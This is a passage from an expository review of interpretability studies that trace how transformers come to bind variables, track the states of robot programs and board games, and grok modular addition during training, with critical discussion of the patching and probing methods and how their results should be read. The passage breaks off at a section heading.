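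Variable binding is the temporary link between a name and a value, such as x = 5 in one program and x = 8 in the next. A conventional computer handles it with addressable memory. The name refers to a location that holds the value, and the same instructions work for any value. Neural networks have no such memory built in. Critics such as Gary Marcus have argued since the 1990s that a network could behave systematically with variables only by implementing a classical system of this sort.

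### The programs

Each program has 17 lines. Each of the first 16 sets a variable to a digit or to an earlier variable, as in a = 5 or c = a, and the last line asks for the value of one variable, as in #c:. Variables are single letters, and every character is a separate token. The network has to follow a chain of one to four assignments from the queried variable back to a digit, which is the root of the chain. The remaining lines form distractor chains, some of which branch off the correct chain.

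The way the programs are generated affects which shortcuts a network can use. Each line had a 30% chance of assigning a digit and otherwise extended an existing chain, chosen with probability proportional to the cube of its length. A chain of four assignments was therefore 64 times as likely to grow as a chain of one. In early experiments with simpler sampling, networks had learned shortcuts such as answering with the value of the longest chain. Cubic weighting prevents this by producing several long chains per program. But it also favours chains that start early, and line 1 always assigns a digit because no variable exists yet. The answer to a long chain is therefore often on line 1 or 2.

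Wu and colleagues generated 500,000 programs, with equal numbers for each chain length, and kept 49,000 of them for testing. The network had 37.8 million weights and 12 layers, each with eight attention heads. Each head copies information from earlier positions, and its own weights determine which positions it reads from and what it copies. Each token position has a vector of 512 numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The network started from random weights and trained only on these programs, by predicting the next token. It went through the training set 15 times, in about 105,400 steps of 64 programs each.

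### One program worked by hand

This shorter program follows the same rules:

```
1  a = 4
2  b = a
3  k = 7
4  r = k
5  m = b
6  d = r
7  w = r
8  #w:
```

Line 7 sets the queried variable w to r, line 4 sets r to k, and line 3 sets k to 7, so the answer is 7, after three assignments. Lines 1, 2 and 5 form a separate distractor chain that ends in 4, and line 6 is a distractor that branches off at r. A network that always answers with the digit on line 1 would output 4.

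To follow the 7 through the network, the experimenter writes a counterfactual program that is identical except for line 3, which now reads k = 2, so the correct answer is 2. An interchange intervention then copies the residual stream vector at one position and layer from the network's run on this program (the source) into its run on the original (the base). If the position is the k on the right of line 4 and the output changes from 7 to 2, the value had reached that k by that layer and the rest of the network used it. If the output stays at 7, the value had not arrived yet, had already been passed to another position, or took a route that bypassed that k. The patching success rate is the share of programs in which the new digit becomes the network's top prediction. Because the intervention replaces a whole vector, it can trace the value's route but does not test whether the network stores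 the value separately from other information in that vector.

The same program can also test whether the network uses a shortcut. If the query is #m:, the chain runs through b and a to the 4 on line 1, so both a lookup and the line-1 rule give the right answer. The counterfactual program now starts with a = 9. If the network copies the digit on line 1 straight to the end, replacing the vector at the final colon after the first layer changes the answer to 9, while replacing the vector at the b on line 5 in a middle layer has no effect. If the network follows the chain, only the middle-layer replacement changes the answer.

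### Two jumps in accuracy

For the first 800 steps, accuracy on the test programs was about 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. The network had learned that the answer is a digit, but not how to choose the right one. Between steps 800 and 1,200, accuracy began to climb steeply, then settled at 56%. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, rose from zero to its maximum over the first 750 steps, so the timing of the climb may partly reflect the training schedule.

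Position explains most of the 56%. The network was right more than 90% of the time when the answer was on line 1, and about 65% of the time when it was on line 2. The network also did better on long chains than on short ones, because long chains tend to have their roots on the first lines. One-step programs were the hardest for a network that relied on position, because their answers can be on any line.

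Accuracy then stayed near 56% for a long time. In their plots, Wu and colleagues mark the start of the second rise at step 14,000, about two passes through the training set, but in the text they date the third phase from step 34,000. Accuracy climbed to 99% and eventually exceeded 99.9% for every chain length and every position of the answer. Five more training runs, started from different random weights, went through the same three phases at similar times. In another run, the researchers left 10% of the combinations of variable and digit out of training, and the network did just as well on those.

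### Shortcut and lookup at successive checkpoints

Wu and colleagues repeated the patching experiment on checkpoints from throughout training, at three kinds of location. A successful swap at the final colon as it enters layer 2 indicates that the network is using the shortcut, since the value has arrived before the network could have followed a chain. Successful swaps at the right-hand side of the assignments in layers 6 to 9 indicate that the value is moving along the chain. A successful swap at the queried variable in layer 10 indicates that the lookup has brought the value to the last line.

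For programs with the answer beyond line 2, where neither shortcut helps, the lookup formed first for short chains and later for longer ones. In one-step programs, swaps began to work first at the digit in layer 6 and then at the queried variable in layer 10, and success rates were high by step 60,000. Two-step programs followed the same pattern later, with the value also passing through a second assignment in layers 7 and 8. In three- and four-step programs, the places further along the chain, in layers 8 and 9, became active even later and more weakly. During the plateau, the network had been most accurate on the long chains, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy by chain length would have inferred the reverse order.

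In the finished network, the value moves forward through the program. In the worked example, heads in layers 6 and 7 would copy it from the 7 on line 3 to the k on line 4. Heads in layers 7 to 9 would then copy it to the r on line 7 and from there to the w in the query. Finally, three heads in layer 11 would copy it to the final colon, where the network produces its answer. One head in layer 8 contributes to both the second and third steps, which suggests that the network reuses one operation across steps.

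The network kept using the shortcut for programs with the answer on line 1. Swaps at the final colon in layer 2 succeeded more than 80% of the time throughout training. These swaps change the digit only at the colon and leave the old one in every assignment in the chain. If the lookup had also delivered its result, the old digit would have reached the colon in layer 11 and competed with the new one. The high success rate therefore suggests that the lookup contributes little for these programs. The network may use the digit on line 1 by default unless the lookup delivers another value. In one-step programs with the answer on line 1, however, the value seems to reach the colon through both the shortcut and the lookup.

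Wu and colleagues conclude from this result that the network built its general mechanism on top of its earlier heuristics and did not replace them. The evidence supports this for line 1 but not for line 2. The caption to their plot for programs with the answer on line 2 describes the shortcut as active only in the initial phase, after which the lookup takes over. However, the main text describes the same plot as covering all programs whose answer is not on line 1, which would make it less informative about line 2. Training seems to have kept the shortcut that was right more than 90% of the time and dropped the one that was right about two-thirds of the time. Gradient descent would be expected to do this, because programs that the network already answers correctly produce little error and so change the weights very little.

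### Numbers and names in separate subspaces

To find the line that defines k, a head has to match the 7 on line 3 to k, so the vector at the 7 must hold the variable name as well as the digit. Wu and colleagues looked for the name and the digit in separate subspaces, using vectors from the right-hand side of assignments as they enter layer 6. They left out programs with the answer on line 1. They reduced each vector from 512 numbers to 256 coordinates with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. They then trained one classifier to read the digit from these coordinates and another to read the variable name, with a penalty that pushed each to use few coordinates. The digit classifier ended up using 10 coordinates and the name classifier 26.

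Swapping only the 10 number coordinates between two programs gave the predicted answer in 92.17% of cases. Swapping only the 26 name coordinates, which should change the variable that the network finds, did so in 87.08%. These rates are far above chance, since the answer is one of ten digits. Unlike distributed alignment search (DAS), this procedure does not train the coordinates to make interventions succeed, so the search is less likely to have created the effect. Wu and colleagues do not report how often swapping 10 or 26 arbitrary coordinates works, which would have been a useful control.

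These swaps cover only the finished network. For earlier stages, there are two-dimensional plots of the same subspaces at steps 1,200, 17,600 and 105,400. The points form increasingly distinct clusters, one for each digit in one set of plots and one for each letter in the other. The plots were made with UMAP, which keeps near neighbours together but distorts larger distances. The digit plots do not show when the digit became available, because the token at that position is the digit itself and even an untrained network has it there. If the coordinates came from the finished network, as the description suggests, these plots show the digits gradually moving into the subspace where they end up. The letter clusters are more informative, because attention has to move the name from the other side of the equals sign. But a cluster does not show that the network uses the information, so without swaps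 at the earlier checkpoints, the plots do not show when the lookup began to use the name.

The researchers also tested whether the network keeps a table of all current variable values, as a program interpreter would. Probes at the end of each line recovered the values of assigned variables with at most 30.87% accuracy, and the complete table with at most 8.90%. Wu and colleagues infer that the network tracks only the bindings it needs. This can't be quite right, because the query comes last and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. While processing line 4, the network has no information about which variable line 17 will query, so it must treat distractor chains the same way as the relevant one. The values are more likely to be spread over the assignments themselves, where the researchers did not probe.

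### What accuracy shows about the lookup

Both jumps added about 44 percentage points to accuracy, but only the second came with the lookup. The same gain in accuracy can therefore reflect very different changes inside a network, and an accuracy of 56% does not show whether variables have begun to form. As with the counting networks, some of the agreement between the second jump and the patching results is guaranteed. On programs with the answer beyond line 2, a network that ignores the root will both answer wrongly and fail every swap. Wu and colleagues do not compare the curves numerically, so their results do not show whether the lookup developed slightly before or after the rise in accuracy.

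The finished network is almost always right, whether it solves a program with the lookup or the shortcut. The two methods differ in accuracy when the program's length changes. Wu and colleagues tested the network on programs with 2 to 25 assignments. It remained accurate when the answer was on line 2 or later. When the answer was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply for programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines, although following the chain would have solved them. The network encodes positions as relative distances, and the digit on line 1 is always 64 tokens before the final colon in programs with 16 assignments, but 48 tokens before it in programs with 12. The errors probably occur because a head that has learned to attend about 64 tokens back misses the digit at other distances. In this network, the lookup is associated with accuracy on unfamiliar programs much more than with accuracy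 on familiar ones.

Four-step chains are harder to interpret because the patching signal in the finished network disappears after the second assignment, even though the network answers these programs almost perfectly. The value may take several routes at once, so that changing one of them does not change the answer. Or the network may trace the names backwards from the last line and fetch the value directly from an early assignment, in which case the later assignments never hold it. In either case, the low patching rate at the expected places would mean that this description of the lookup is incomplete, not that the network lacks one.

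Tests with longer chains raise the same doubt. Wu and colleagues report high accuracy on chains of up to 13 steps when the answer is not on the first lines, and take this as evidence of a systematic mechanism. But a mechanism that starts in layer 6 and advances one assignment per layer would run out of layers well before the thirteenth step. If these programs kept the usual 16 assignments, a 13-step chain would leave only three other lines, so nearly every variable would lead to the right answer and a rough guess would often succeed. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) gives a more general reason for caution, because it found that in large language models the layer-by-layer order described in earlier work held for two-step questions but broke down increasingly as the number of steps grew.

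### Other tasks and larger models

All the interventions come from one training run of one architecture on one artificial language. Later studies extend the task but do not repeat the experiment. In the closest one, *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Either number could be given directly or through a variable, as in b = 17 followed by b + 19. They scattered meaningless filler tokens through the sequences so that the network could not rely on fixed positions.

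This network also improved in jumps, but its first stage was a useful part of the final solution. It first learned to add numbers given directly. Accuracy on sums with variables then rose sharply between steps 5,300 and 5,400, just as attention began to connect each variable in the sum to the number assigned to it. The network passed those numbers to the addition mechanism it already had. Before this jump, a probe could already read a variable's name from the position of its number with about 80% accuracy, so half of the binding was in place before it had much effect on performance. A later jump, between steps 14,500 and 16,000, came when the network learned to handle the variable b in a position where training had never put it. Exoo and colleagues analyzed one run in detail. A second run showed similar jumps at different times, and its late difficulty involved a different letter.

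Neither study shows directly that the new mechanism caused the jump in accuracy. This could be tested by installing the mechanism early. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports such an experiment on three other tasks. Imposing the attention patterns of a few important heads on the checkpoint just before a jump raised the probability of the right answer, and the effect grew with the number of heads. A similar result in the variable-lookup network, using its heads in layers 6 to 11, would be much stronger evidence than the fact that the mechanism and accuracy rise together.

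Why the shortcut comes first is a separate question. Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, propose that attention to easy surface patterns holds back the learning of bindings. A head gives each earlier token a score and turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. If one distracting token dominates, the token that matters receives a share of about

$$A \approx e^{-(s_{\text{distract}} - s_{\text{correct}})}$$

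where the two values of $s$ are the scores. The signal that would raise the correct token's score is proportional to $A$. With a gap of 5 between the scores, $A$ is about 0.007, so the head hardly learns to look elsewhere even while its answers are wrong. In a small transformer trained on assignments and sums, blocking the training signal from punctuation such as = and ; brought the rise in accuracy forward, and adding noise to the signal from variables delayed it. The distracting tokens in this theory are punctuation marks, not the digit on line 1. But a head that always reads line 1 would face the same difficulty, which might explain the long plateau at 56%.

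Whether a shortcut survives seems to depend on the task and the training data. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) found another case in which a shortcut survived alongside a more general method. Their transformer saw sequences of facts such as kc = f and had to complete the last fact in each. The letters' meanings changed from one sequence to the next. If the same fact had appeared earlier in the sequence, the transformer could copy the answer. Accuracy on questions whose answers could not be copied stayed low for a while and then rose abruptly, but the trained network still copied whenever it could. When the researchers inserted a false copy of the fact, the attention head responsible for copying promoted the false answer along with the true one.

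In *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), by contrast, small transformers first learned to rely on the token in a fixed position, but in up to 77% of training runs they later displaced this shortcut and generalized. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) finds that the structure of the training data influences whether a transformer learns a position or a general lookup, and warns that positional solutions can be nearly perfect on familiar sequences but fail at new lengths. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) reports that, in networks that judge whether two points in a graph are connected, leaving graphs beyond the network's capacity out of the training data suppressed a heuristic and strengthened the general algorithm. Training on programs of varied length might similarly suppress the line-1 shortcut, but Wu and colleagues kept the length fixed.

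Large language models are much worse at this task than the small transformer trained for it. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (Jin, Deng and Wang, 2026) tested thirteen pretrained models on similar chains with words as values. The models could follow only 1.4 to 3.6 lines while choosing the right one of three values at least 80% of the time. In one of them, the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, the value stayed where the program had assigned it until about layer 32 while, at the last line, the model traced the names back through the chain. The value then moved to the end in one step. A network can therefore look up variables without passing the value from line to line, and patching at the places that suit the small transformer would miss this.

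Jin and colleagues then added a small trainable adjustment at a single layer of Qwen3-8B and froze all the original weights. Accuracy on 24-line chains with two possible values rose from 15.5% to 99%. The adjustment acts on each token separately, so the model's existing attention heads must have carried the information between lines. With the adjustment, information about which chain an assignment belonged to began to pass from one assignment to another, sometimes advancing three or four lines in a single layer. This shows that a transformer doesn't need one layer per step to follow a long chain.

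The same procedure, applied to checkpoints of another model, OLMo, shows a clearer gap between ability and accuracy than it did in the small transformer. With an adjustment newly trained at each checkpoint, OLMo could follow 10.2 lines after 84 billion tokens of pretraining and 23.7 lines after 336 billion. Without the adjustment, it stayed below two lines throughout, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed most of the change.

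## Program states inside a language model trained on code

In the variable-lookup task, every value the network needed was written somewhere in the program. A running program also has quantities that its text never states, such as the direction a robot faces halfway through its instructions. In *Evidence of Meaning in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) tested a transformer throughout its training and found that a probe could read the robot's state more accurately as the transformer got better at writing programs. This early result came from probes alone, and they later revised it using longer programs, stronger probes and a second control.

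### Robot programs and their hidden states

The programs are in Karel, a teaching language from the 1970s in which a robot moves around a grid. In this version, the grid is 8 by 8 squares, some with obstacles or markers. The five instructions are to move forward one square, turn right, turn left, put down a marker and pick one up. There are no loops or conditions.

Jin and Rinard generated a million random programs and trained a model with 350 million weights from scratch to predict the next token. Each training text contains a specification followed by a program. The specification gives five input grids and the five output grids that the program produces from them. To test the model, they gave it new specifications and had it write the programs. A program was correct if it turned all five inputs into the right outputs, even if it differed from the program used to create the specification.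 The model's generative accuracy is the share of its programs that were correct.

In the first version of the study, the training programs had one to eight instructions, and the model reached 96.4% after 64,000 steps. In the revised version, the programs had six to ten instructions, and the model reached 92.4% after about 76,000 steps.

If the robot faces north in an input grid and the program is `turnRight`, `move`, `turnRight`, it faces east after the first and second instructions and south after the third. The text shows the grid before and after the program, but not the two states in between. Tracking those states would make it easier for a model to choose the next instruction, but training doesn't directly reward the model for tracking them.

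### How semantic content is measured

At regular intervals during training, Jin and Rinard had the current checkpoint write programs for specifications from the training and test sets. At each token, they recorded the model's hidden states and averaged them over all layers into a list of 1,024 numbers. They also ran the unfinished program to find the robot's true state at that point. They discarded text that was not a valid program but kept valid programs that failed their specifications.

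They then trained a new probe for each checkpoint to read the robot's state from the 1,024 numbers. They call the probe's accuracy on the test-set recordings the model's semantic content. In the first version, the probe was linear and predicted the robot's direction on all five inputs, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. In the revised version, probes also predicted the robot's position and whether an obstacle was in front of it.

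The revised version uses three strengths of probe. A linear probe only multiplies the numbers by fixed weights and adds them up. The other two are small neural networks with one or two hidden layers, which can find more complicated encodings but can also do more of the calculation themselves. At the end of training, the linear probe was right about the direction after three instructions 49.8% of the time, the one-layer probe 76.7% and the two-layer probe 86.8%.

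### Phases of training and the regression

In MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*, Jin compares the three phases the model went through to a child learning to speak. At first the model produced repetitive output, which he likens to babbling. It then learned the language's syntax and wrote programs that looked plausible but did not work. In the last phase, its programs increasingly met the specification.

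In the first version of their paper, Jin and Rinard compared semantic content with generative accuracy over all of training and found an R² of 0.968 (p < 0.001). R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for. In the revised version, they used only the second half of training, when they say the model learned what the instructions mean.

The early checkpoints are hard to interpret because each probe is applied to programs that the checkpoint wrote. If a model just repeats `putMarker`, the robot never turns, so a probe that can recover the starting direction will always predict the robot's direction correctly. Semantic content would then be high because the programs are trivial. A change in what the model writes can therefore change the score even if the model represents program states just as well as before.

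The revised version also includes a harder test. Jin and Rinard replaced the output grids with empty ones and made the model follow the random program behind each specification instead of writing its own. Semantic content in this test still rose with ordinary generative accuracy over the second half of training. For the state after the latest completed instruction, R² between the two was 0.84 with the linear probe, 0.82 with the one-layer probe (p < 0.001 for both) and 0.70 with the two-layer probe (p = 0.005). Across all three probes and five program states, from two back to two ahead, R² ranged from 0.59 to 0.90, and p was at most 0.015.

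### States the program has not yet reached

Jin and Rinard also trained probes to predict the robot's direction after the next one or two instructions, before the model had written them. In the first version, the probes' accuracy also rose as the language model trained, and it correlated with generative accuracy, with an R² of 0.919 for one instruction ahead and 0.900 for two.

A probe might predict future directions by reading the current direction and guessing. Three of the five instructions leave the direction unchanged, so "the same as now" is a good guess. Jin and Rinard calculated that the best possible guess from the true current direction would be right 62.2% of the time one step ahead and 40.7% two steps ahead. When the probe for the current direction was right, the probes for future directions scored 68.4% and 61.0%. They conclude that the model represents the meaning of instructions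 it has yet to generate.

This comparison has two weaknesses. The guessing limits cover all the test cases, while the probes' scores cover only cases in which the current direction was easy enough to read. The specification also shows the robot's final direction, as an arrow in each output grid. At the end of training, the programs the model wrote averaged only about 1.6 instructions, so a state one or two steps ahead was often the final state. In those cases, the probe could have read the "future" direction from the model's representation of the output grid.

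A result from the revised version fits the original conclusion better. Late in training, the present and future program states were easier to read from the hidden states when the model wrote its own program than when it had to follow the program behind the specification. Both programs produce the same output grids, so knowing the outputs does not readily explain the difference. The difference would be expected if the hidden states already carry information about the model's own next choice.

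### Could the probe be running the program?

Semantic content could also be high if the model stores only the starting grids and the instructions so far, and the probe learns to work out the robot's direction from them. Jin compares the probe to a forensic analyst who receives a pile of data and an explanation of how the robot moves. Even if the data contains only the raw instructions, the analyst can follow them and report the robot's movements.

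To test this, Jin and Rinard changed the meaning of the instructions for the probe but not for the model.

1. They kept the hidden states they had already recorded and left the model as it was.
2. They gave each instruction the meaning of another one. `turnRight` now meant "move", `move` meant "turn left", `turnLeft` and `pickMarker` meant "turn right", and `putMarker` meant "turn left".
3. They ran every recorded program again under the new meanings, which gave a different sequence of robot states for the same text.
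4. They trained a new probe to read these new states from the old hidden states.
5. They compared its accuracy with that of the original probe.

The program from the earlier example shows how the two sets of states differ:

| Instruction in the text | Direction, original meaning | Direction, changed meaning |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | north | north |
| `turnRight` | east | north |
| `move` | east | west |
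| `turnRight` | south | west |

If the hidden states contain only the instructions, the two probes have similar tasks, since one set of rules should be about as easy to follow as another. But if the hidden states contain the direction under the original meanings, the new probe has a harder task, because no fixed translation from old directions to new ones will work. In the example, "east" has to become "north" after the first instruction and "west" after the second.

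In the first version, the linear probe did much worse with the changed meanings at all five points in the program, and for past states it barely did better than guessing. This counts against the idea that the model stores only a transcript and all the interpretation happens in the linear probe.

The revised version adds a milder change, called the flip, which only swaps left and right turns. The table shows results for the harder test, without output grids, for the state after the latest completed instruction. Each cell lists the probe's accuracy at the end of training, then the R² from the regression against generative accuracy.

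| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right exchanged | All five instructions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 60.5% (0.84) | 59.8% (0.80) | 51.5% (0.56) |
| one hidden layer | 79.8% (0.82) | 79.5% (0.80) | 64.7% (0.56) |
| two hidden layers | 82.5% (0.70) | 82.4% (0.71) | 77.7% (0.52) |

Exchanging left and right made almost no difference. Jin and Rinard point out that this usually produces a mirror image of the robot's path, which a probe can work out from the original states. Changing all five instructions lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points for the probe with one hidden layer but only 5 for the probe with two. The two-layer probe could therefore recover most of the states of a program run in a way the model had never learned. The model's hidden states probably contain a good record of the instructions as well as the original program states, and it is hard to tell how much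 each contributes to a strong probe's accuracy.

Memory could also explain some of the probes' success, because the model doesn't need to calculate a state it has seen as an output in training. In the revised version, every training program had at least six instructions, so no output grid showed the state after one to five instructions. The two-layer probe still correctly identified the direction after those shorter sequences 87% to 89% of the time. The linear probe did best after six instructions, the shortest length for which the model had seen outputs. Jin and Rinard take this as a sign that the model recalls some states and works out others.

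### A stricter version of the control

A year later, in *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) identified two weaknesses in their own control. First, the model had been given the output grids while it wrote its programs, and these grids carry information about what the instructions really do. Second, the changed meanings may have been harder for any probe to follow. Two of the five instructions turn the robot under the original meanings, compared with four under the changed ones. A probe that always predicts that the latest instruction did not change the robot's direction would therefore be right for 60% of random instructions under the original meanings and 20% under the changed ones. This difference, rather than anything about the model, may explain some of the drop in accuracy.

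Their stricter control uses random programs and puts the input grid where the output grid would be. It rotates the meanings of only three instructions, `move`, `turnRight` and `turnLeft`, so the new language has as many turns and moves as the old one. The new language would be equally easy for a model trained on it, which makes the comparison fair. The difference in accuracy between the two probes was still positive at the end of training for all three probe strengths. This is better evidence that the model had learned something about the states themselves.

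The differences were much smaller than the raw accuracies suggest. The training texts had shown the true states after six to ten instructions as outputs. For these states, the one-layer probe was right about 48% of the time, 12 points more than with the rotated meanings. For shorter and longer sequences, it was right about 52% of the time, but this was only 4 points more than with the rotated meanings. Jin and Rinard conclude that a higher probe accuracy does not necessarily mean the model represents the states better. This weakens the original regression, which used raw accuracy. When Jin and Rinard exchanged only left and right, the difference was around zero, as it was in the flip.

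These controls do not test whether the model uses the states, because they do not intervene on the model's calculation. Rinard told MIT News that the results were consistent with the model using the states, but said "our experiments are not designed to answer this next question."

### Two curves that rise together

Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, whether or not one supports the other. If one rises by 1 point at each checkpoint and the other by 9, their R² is 1. The number of training steps would also correlate with both semantic content and generative accuracy. A high R² across checkpoints therefore can't show that the model writes better programs because it represents states better. Learning to write better programs might instead improve the representations, or some other change might improve both.

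The small p values do not solve this problem. They are valid only if the points scatter independently around the line, but successive checkpoints are the same network at slightly later stages of training. The R² and p values in the revised version also come from regressions on only nine checkpoints.

The model did not need to learn which states would result from the changed meanings, such as `move` meaning "turn left", yet the probes' accuracy on these false states also rose with generative accuracy. For two states back, the linear probe's R² was 0.69 (p = 0.006). Nine of the fifteen combinations of probe and point in the program had an R² above 0.5 and a p value below 0.05. The false states are partly predictable from the true ones, which may explain some of this correlation. But probe accuracy can evidently correlate strongly with generative accuracy even for states that don't matter for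 the task.

Jin and Rinard also correlated generative accuracy with the gap between the probes for true and changed meanings. This is a better measure because an improvement that helps both probes equally cancels out. With all five meanings changed, R² was between 0.48 and 0.93 and every p value was below 0.04. But the gap also grows during training, so the same objection applies. One way to address it would be to remove the overall trend and test whether a checkpoint with unusually high semantic content for its stage of training also writes unusually good programs. Another is to change how well models represent states and measure the effect on their performance.

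### Changing the states or how well models learn them

In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to solve Rubik's Cubes. They first trained some models to predict the colour of every square after a series of random moves. They varied the amount of this preparation across 41 models for each of two cube sizes and kept the later training the same. The later training ended with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and receives a reward for those that work.

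Models from which a probe could read the cube's state more accurately gained more from reinforcement learning. The correlation (r) was 0.80 for the small cube and 0.35 for the standard one, rising to 0.94 and 0.84 when the models with the least accurate states were left out. Gupta and colleagues argue that these barely prepared models were a special case, but the correlation for the standard cube depends heavily on excluding them. Probe accuracy for the standard cube also correlated closely with the share of cubes solved, with an r of 0.96 before reinforcement learning and 0.98 after it.

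This comparison is between models, so it avoids the problem of the shared rise over training time. But extra preparation could improve both the states and the solutions without one depending on the other. In a more informative comparison, models that learned to predict states and moves together also solved more cubes than models that learned only moves from the same solutions. Gupta and colleagues then used the probes' directions to replace the current cube state in a model with a different one. Models trained on states chose a move suited to the inserted state more often, which suggests that they relied on it more.

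Similar edits work in models that predict legal moves in the board game Othello. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026), changing the board state inside the model made it predict almost exactly the legal moves for the new board, even after several edits at once. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that such edits also steer models trained on several versions of the rules. It applies the edits at all eight layers at once, which it notes may be stronger than necessary.

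Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess models and measured how often an opponent could lead each one into an illegal move. Training a model to predict the board state as well as the next move, however, made little difference. Against an opponent that played random legal moves, a model trained on ten million random games made an illegal move in 67% of games without board-state prediction and 70% with it. For a model trained on human games, the rates were 11% without it and 8% with it.

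Balogh and Jelasity also tried an opponent that always chose the legal move that made the probe's reading of the board least accurate. If the model chose its moves from the board state that the probe reads, it should have made more illegal moves against this opponent than against random play. The model trained on ten million random games made fewer, 54% compared with 67%. They conclude that in most of their models the board state found by the probe plays no causal role in predicting the next move.

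## Internal structure and test accuracy in modular addition

The experiments on robot programs and chess looked for a state without knowing what calculation might use it. For small networks that learn modular addition, researchers have worked out most of the calculation and can follow its parts through training. Modular addition keeps only the remainder of a sum after division by a fixed number, as on a clock, where 10 plus 3 is 1. Networks that learn it from a limited set of examples often answer the training examples correctly early on, do poorly on unseen ones for thousands of steps, and then become almost perfect on those too. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported this pattern, called grokking, in 2022.

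### Addition by rotation

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. Each epoch was one step on the whole training set. They used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy approached 100% only after about 10,000 epochs.

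The trained network places each number on a circle. The number $a$ becomes the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ and the frequency $k$ is the number of times that the sequence from 0 to 112 winds round the circle. The network's input weights supply the cosine and sine of $wa$ and $wb$, and the later layers combine them through two school identities:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

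$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The network then scores every candidate answer $c$:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

The score is highest, at 1, when $c$ is the correct remainder. The network doesn't have to divide, because a full turn around the circle leads back to the same point.

The same calculation is easy to check by hand with 5 in place of 113. With $k = 1$, each unit is a step of 72 degrees. To add 3 and 4, the network uses the angles 216 and 288 degrees. Their cosines are -0.81 and 0.31, and their sines are -0.59 and -0.95. The first identity gives -0.81 for the cosine of the sum and the second gives 0.59 for its sine, so the angle is 144 degrees, or two steps. The answer is 2, the remainder when 7 is divided by 5. The table gives the score of each candidate, first for $k = 1$, then for $k = 2$, where each step is 144 degrees.

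| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | -0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | -0.81 |
| Score with k = 2 | 0.31 | -0.81 | 1.00 | -0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | -0.50 | -0.50 | 2.00 | -0.50 | -0.50 |

Either frequency alone gives the right answer the highest score, but adding them widens the gap to the next-highest score from 0.69 to 2.50. Adding frequencies matters more when the modulus is larger. The network of Nanda and colleagues used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With frequency 14 alone, the right answer would score 1 and an answer that is off by eight would score 0.998. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the other scores 1.4.

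The causal variable in this algorithm is the sum, stored as an angle. Nanda and colleagues did not swap it between inputs, so there is no IIA for this network. They instead replaced or removed parts of the calculation and measured the loss, a penalty that training reduces and that grows as the network gives the right answer a lower probability. Of the 512 neurons, 433 responded mostly to a single frequency, and replacing their activations with simple formulas in sines and cosines raised the loss by only 3%. Keeping only the five frequencies in the network's scores lowered the loss by 70%. Removing the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines of the sum to the output raised the loss to 5.27, above the 4.73 that comes from guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

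### Two progress measures

Nanda and colleagues used these removals to define two measures that they could apply to every checkpoint. For both, they first wrote the network's scores for all pairs of inputs as a sum of waves.

- Restricted loss keeps only the waves that depend on the sum at the five key frequencies, plus a constant. It falls when the algorithm's part of the output can do the task by itself.
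- Excluded loss removes the five key frequencies and keeps everything else. The researchers measured it on the training examples, where a memorized answer should survive the removal and an answer that comes from the algorithm should not.

The two measures divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
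| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | low | high | begins to fall | rises |
| Clean-up | 9,400 to 14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The network keeps learning during circuit formation, even though training and test loss hardly move. Excluded loss rises, which shows that the network's answers to the training examples depend more and more on the five frequencies. The total size of the weights also falls during this phase, then drops sharply during clean-up.

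### Which accuracy the structure leads

The algorithm begins to contribute substantially after the network already answers its training examples correctly, but thousands of epochs before test accuracy rises. A study of a single training run could therefore report that alignment lags behind performance if it plotted only training accuracy, or that alignment leads performance if it plotted only test accuracy.

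Internal structure and test accuracy can also develop together. Nanda and colleagues found that with enough training data, training and test loss fall sharply together, with no gap between them. This may be why accuracy and alignment rose at similar times in the counting networks, whose sequences were too varied to memorize. The amount of data can thus change when structure forms relative to the rise in test accuracy, even if the final algorithm is the same.

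The researchers also took the five frequencies used for restricted loss from the finished network and then looked for them in earlier checkpoints, so the measure would miss an early circuit that used other frequencies and later disappeared. Memorization can affect restricted loss too. The waves are fitted to the scores for all pairs, including the training pairs, so a memorized answer to one pair can improve the restricted score of an unseen pair with the same sum. This effect was evidently small at first, because restricted loss stayed high throughout the memorization phase. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cannot predict when test accuracy will jump.

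### Why test accuracy waits

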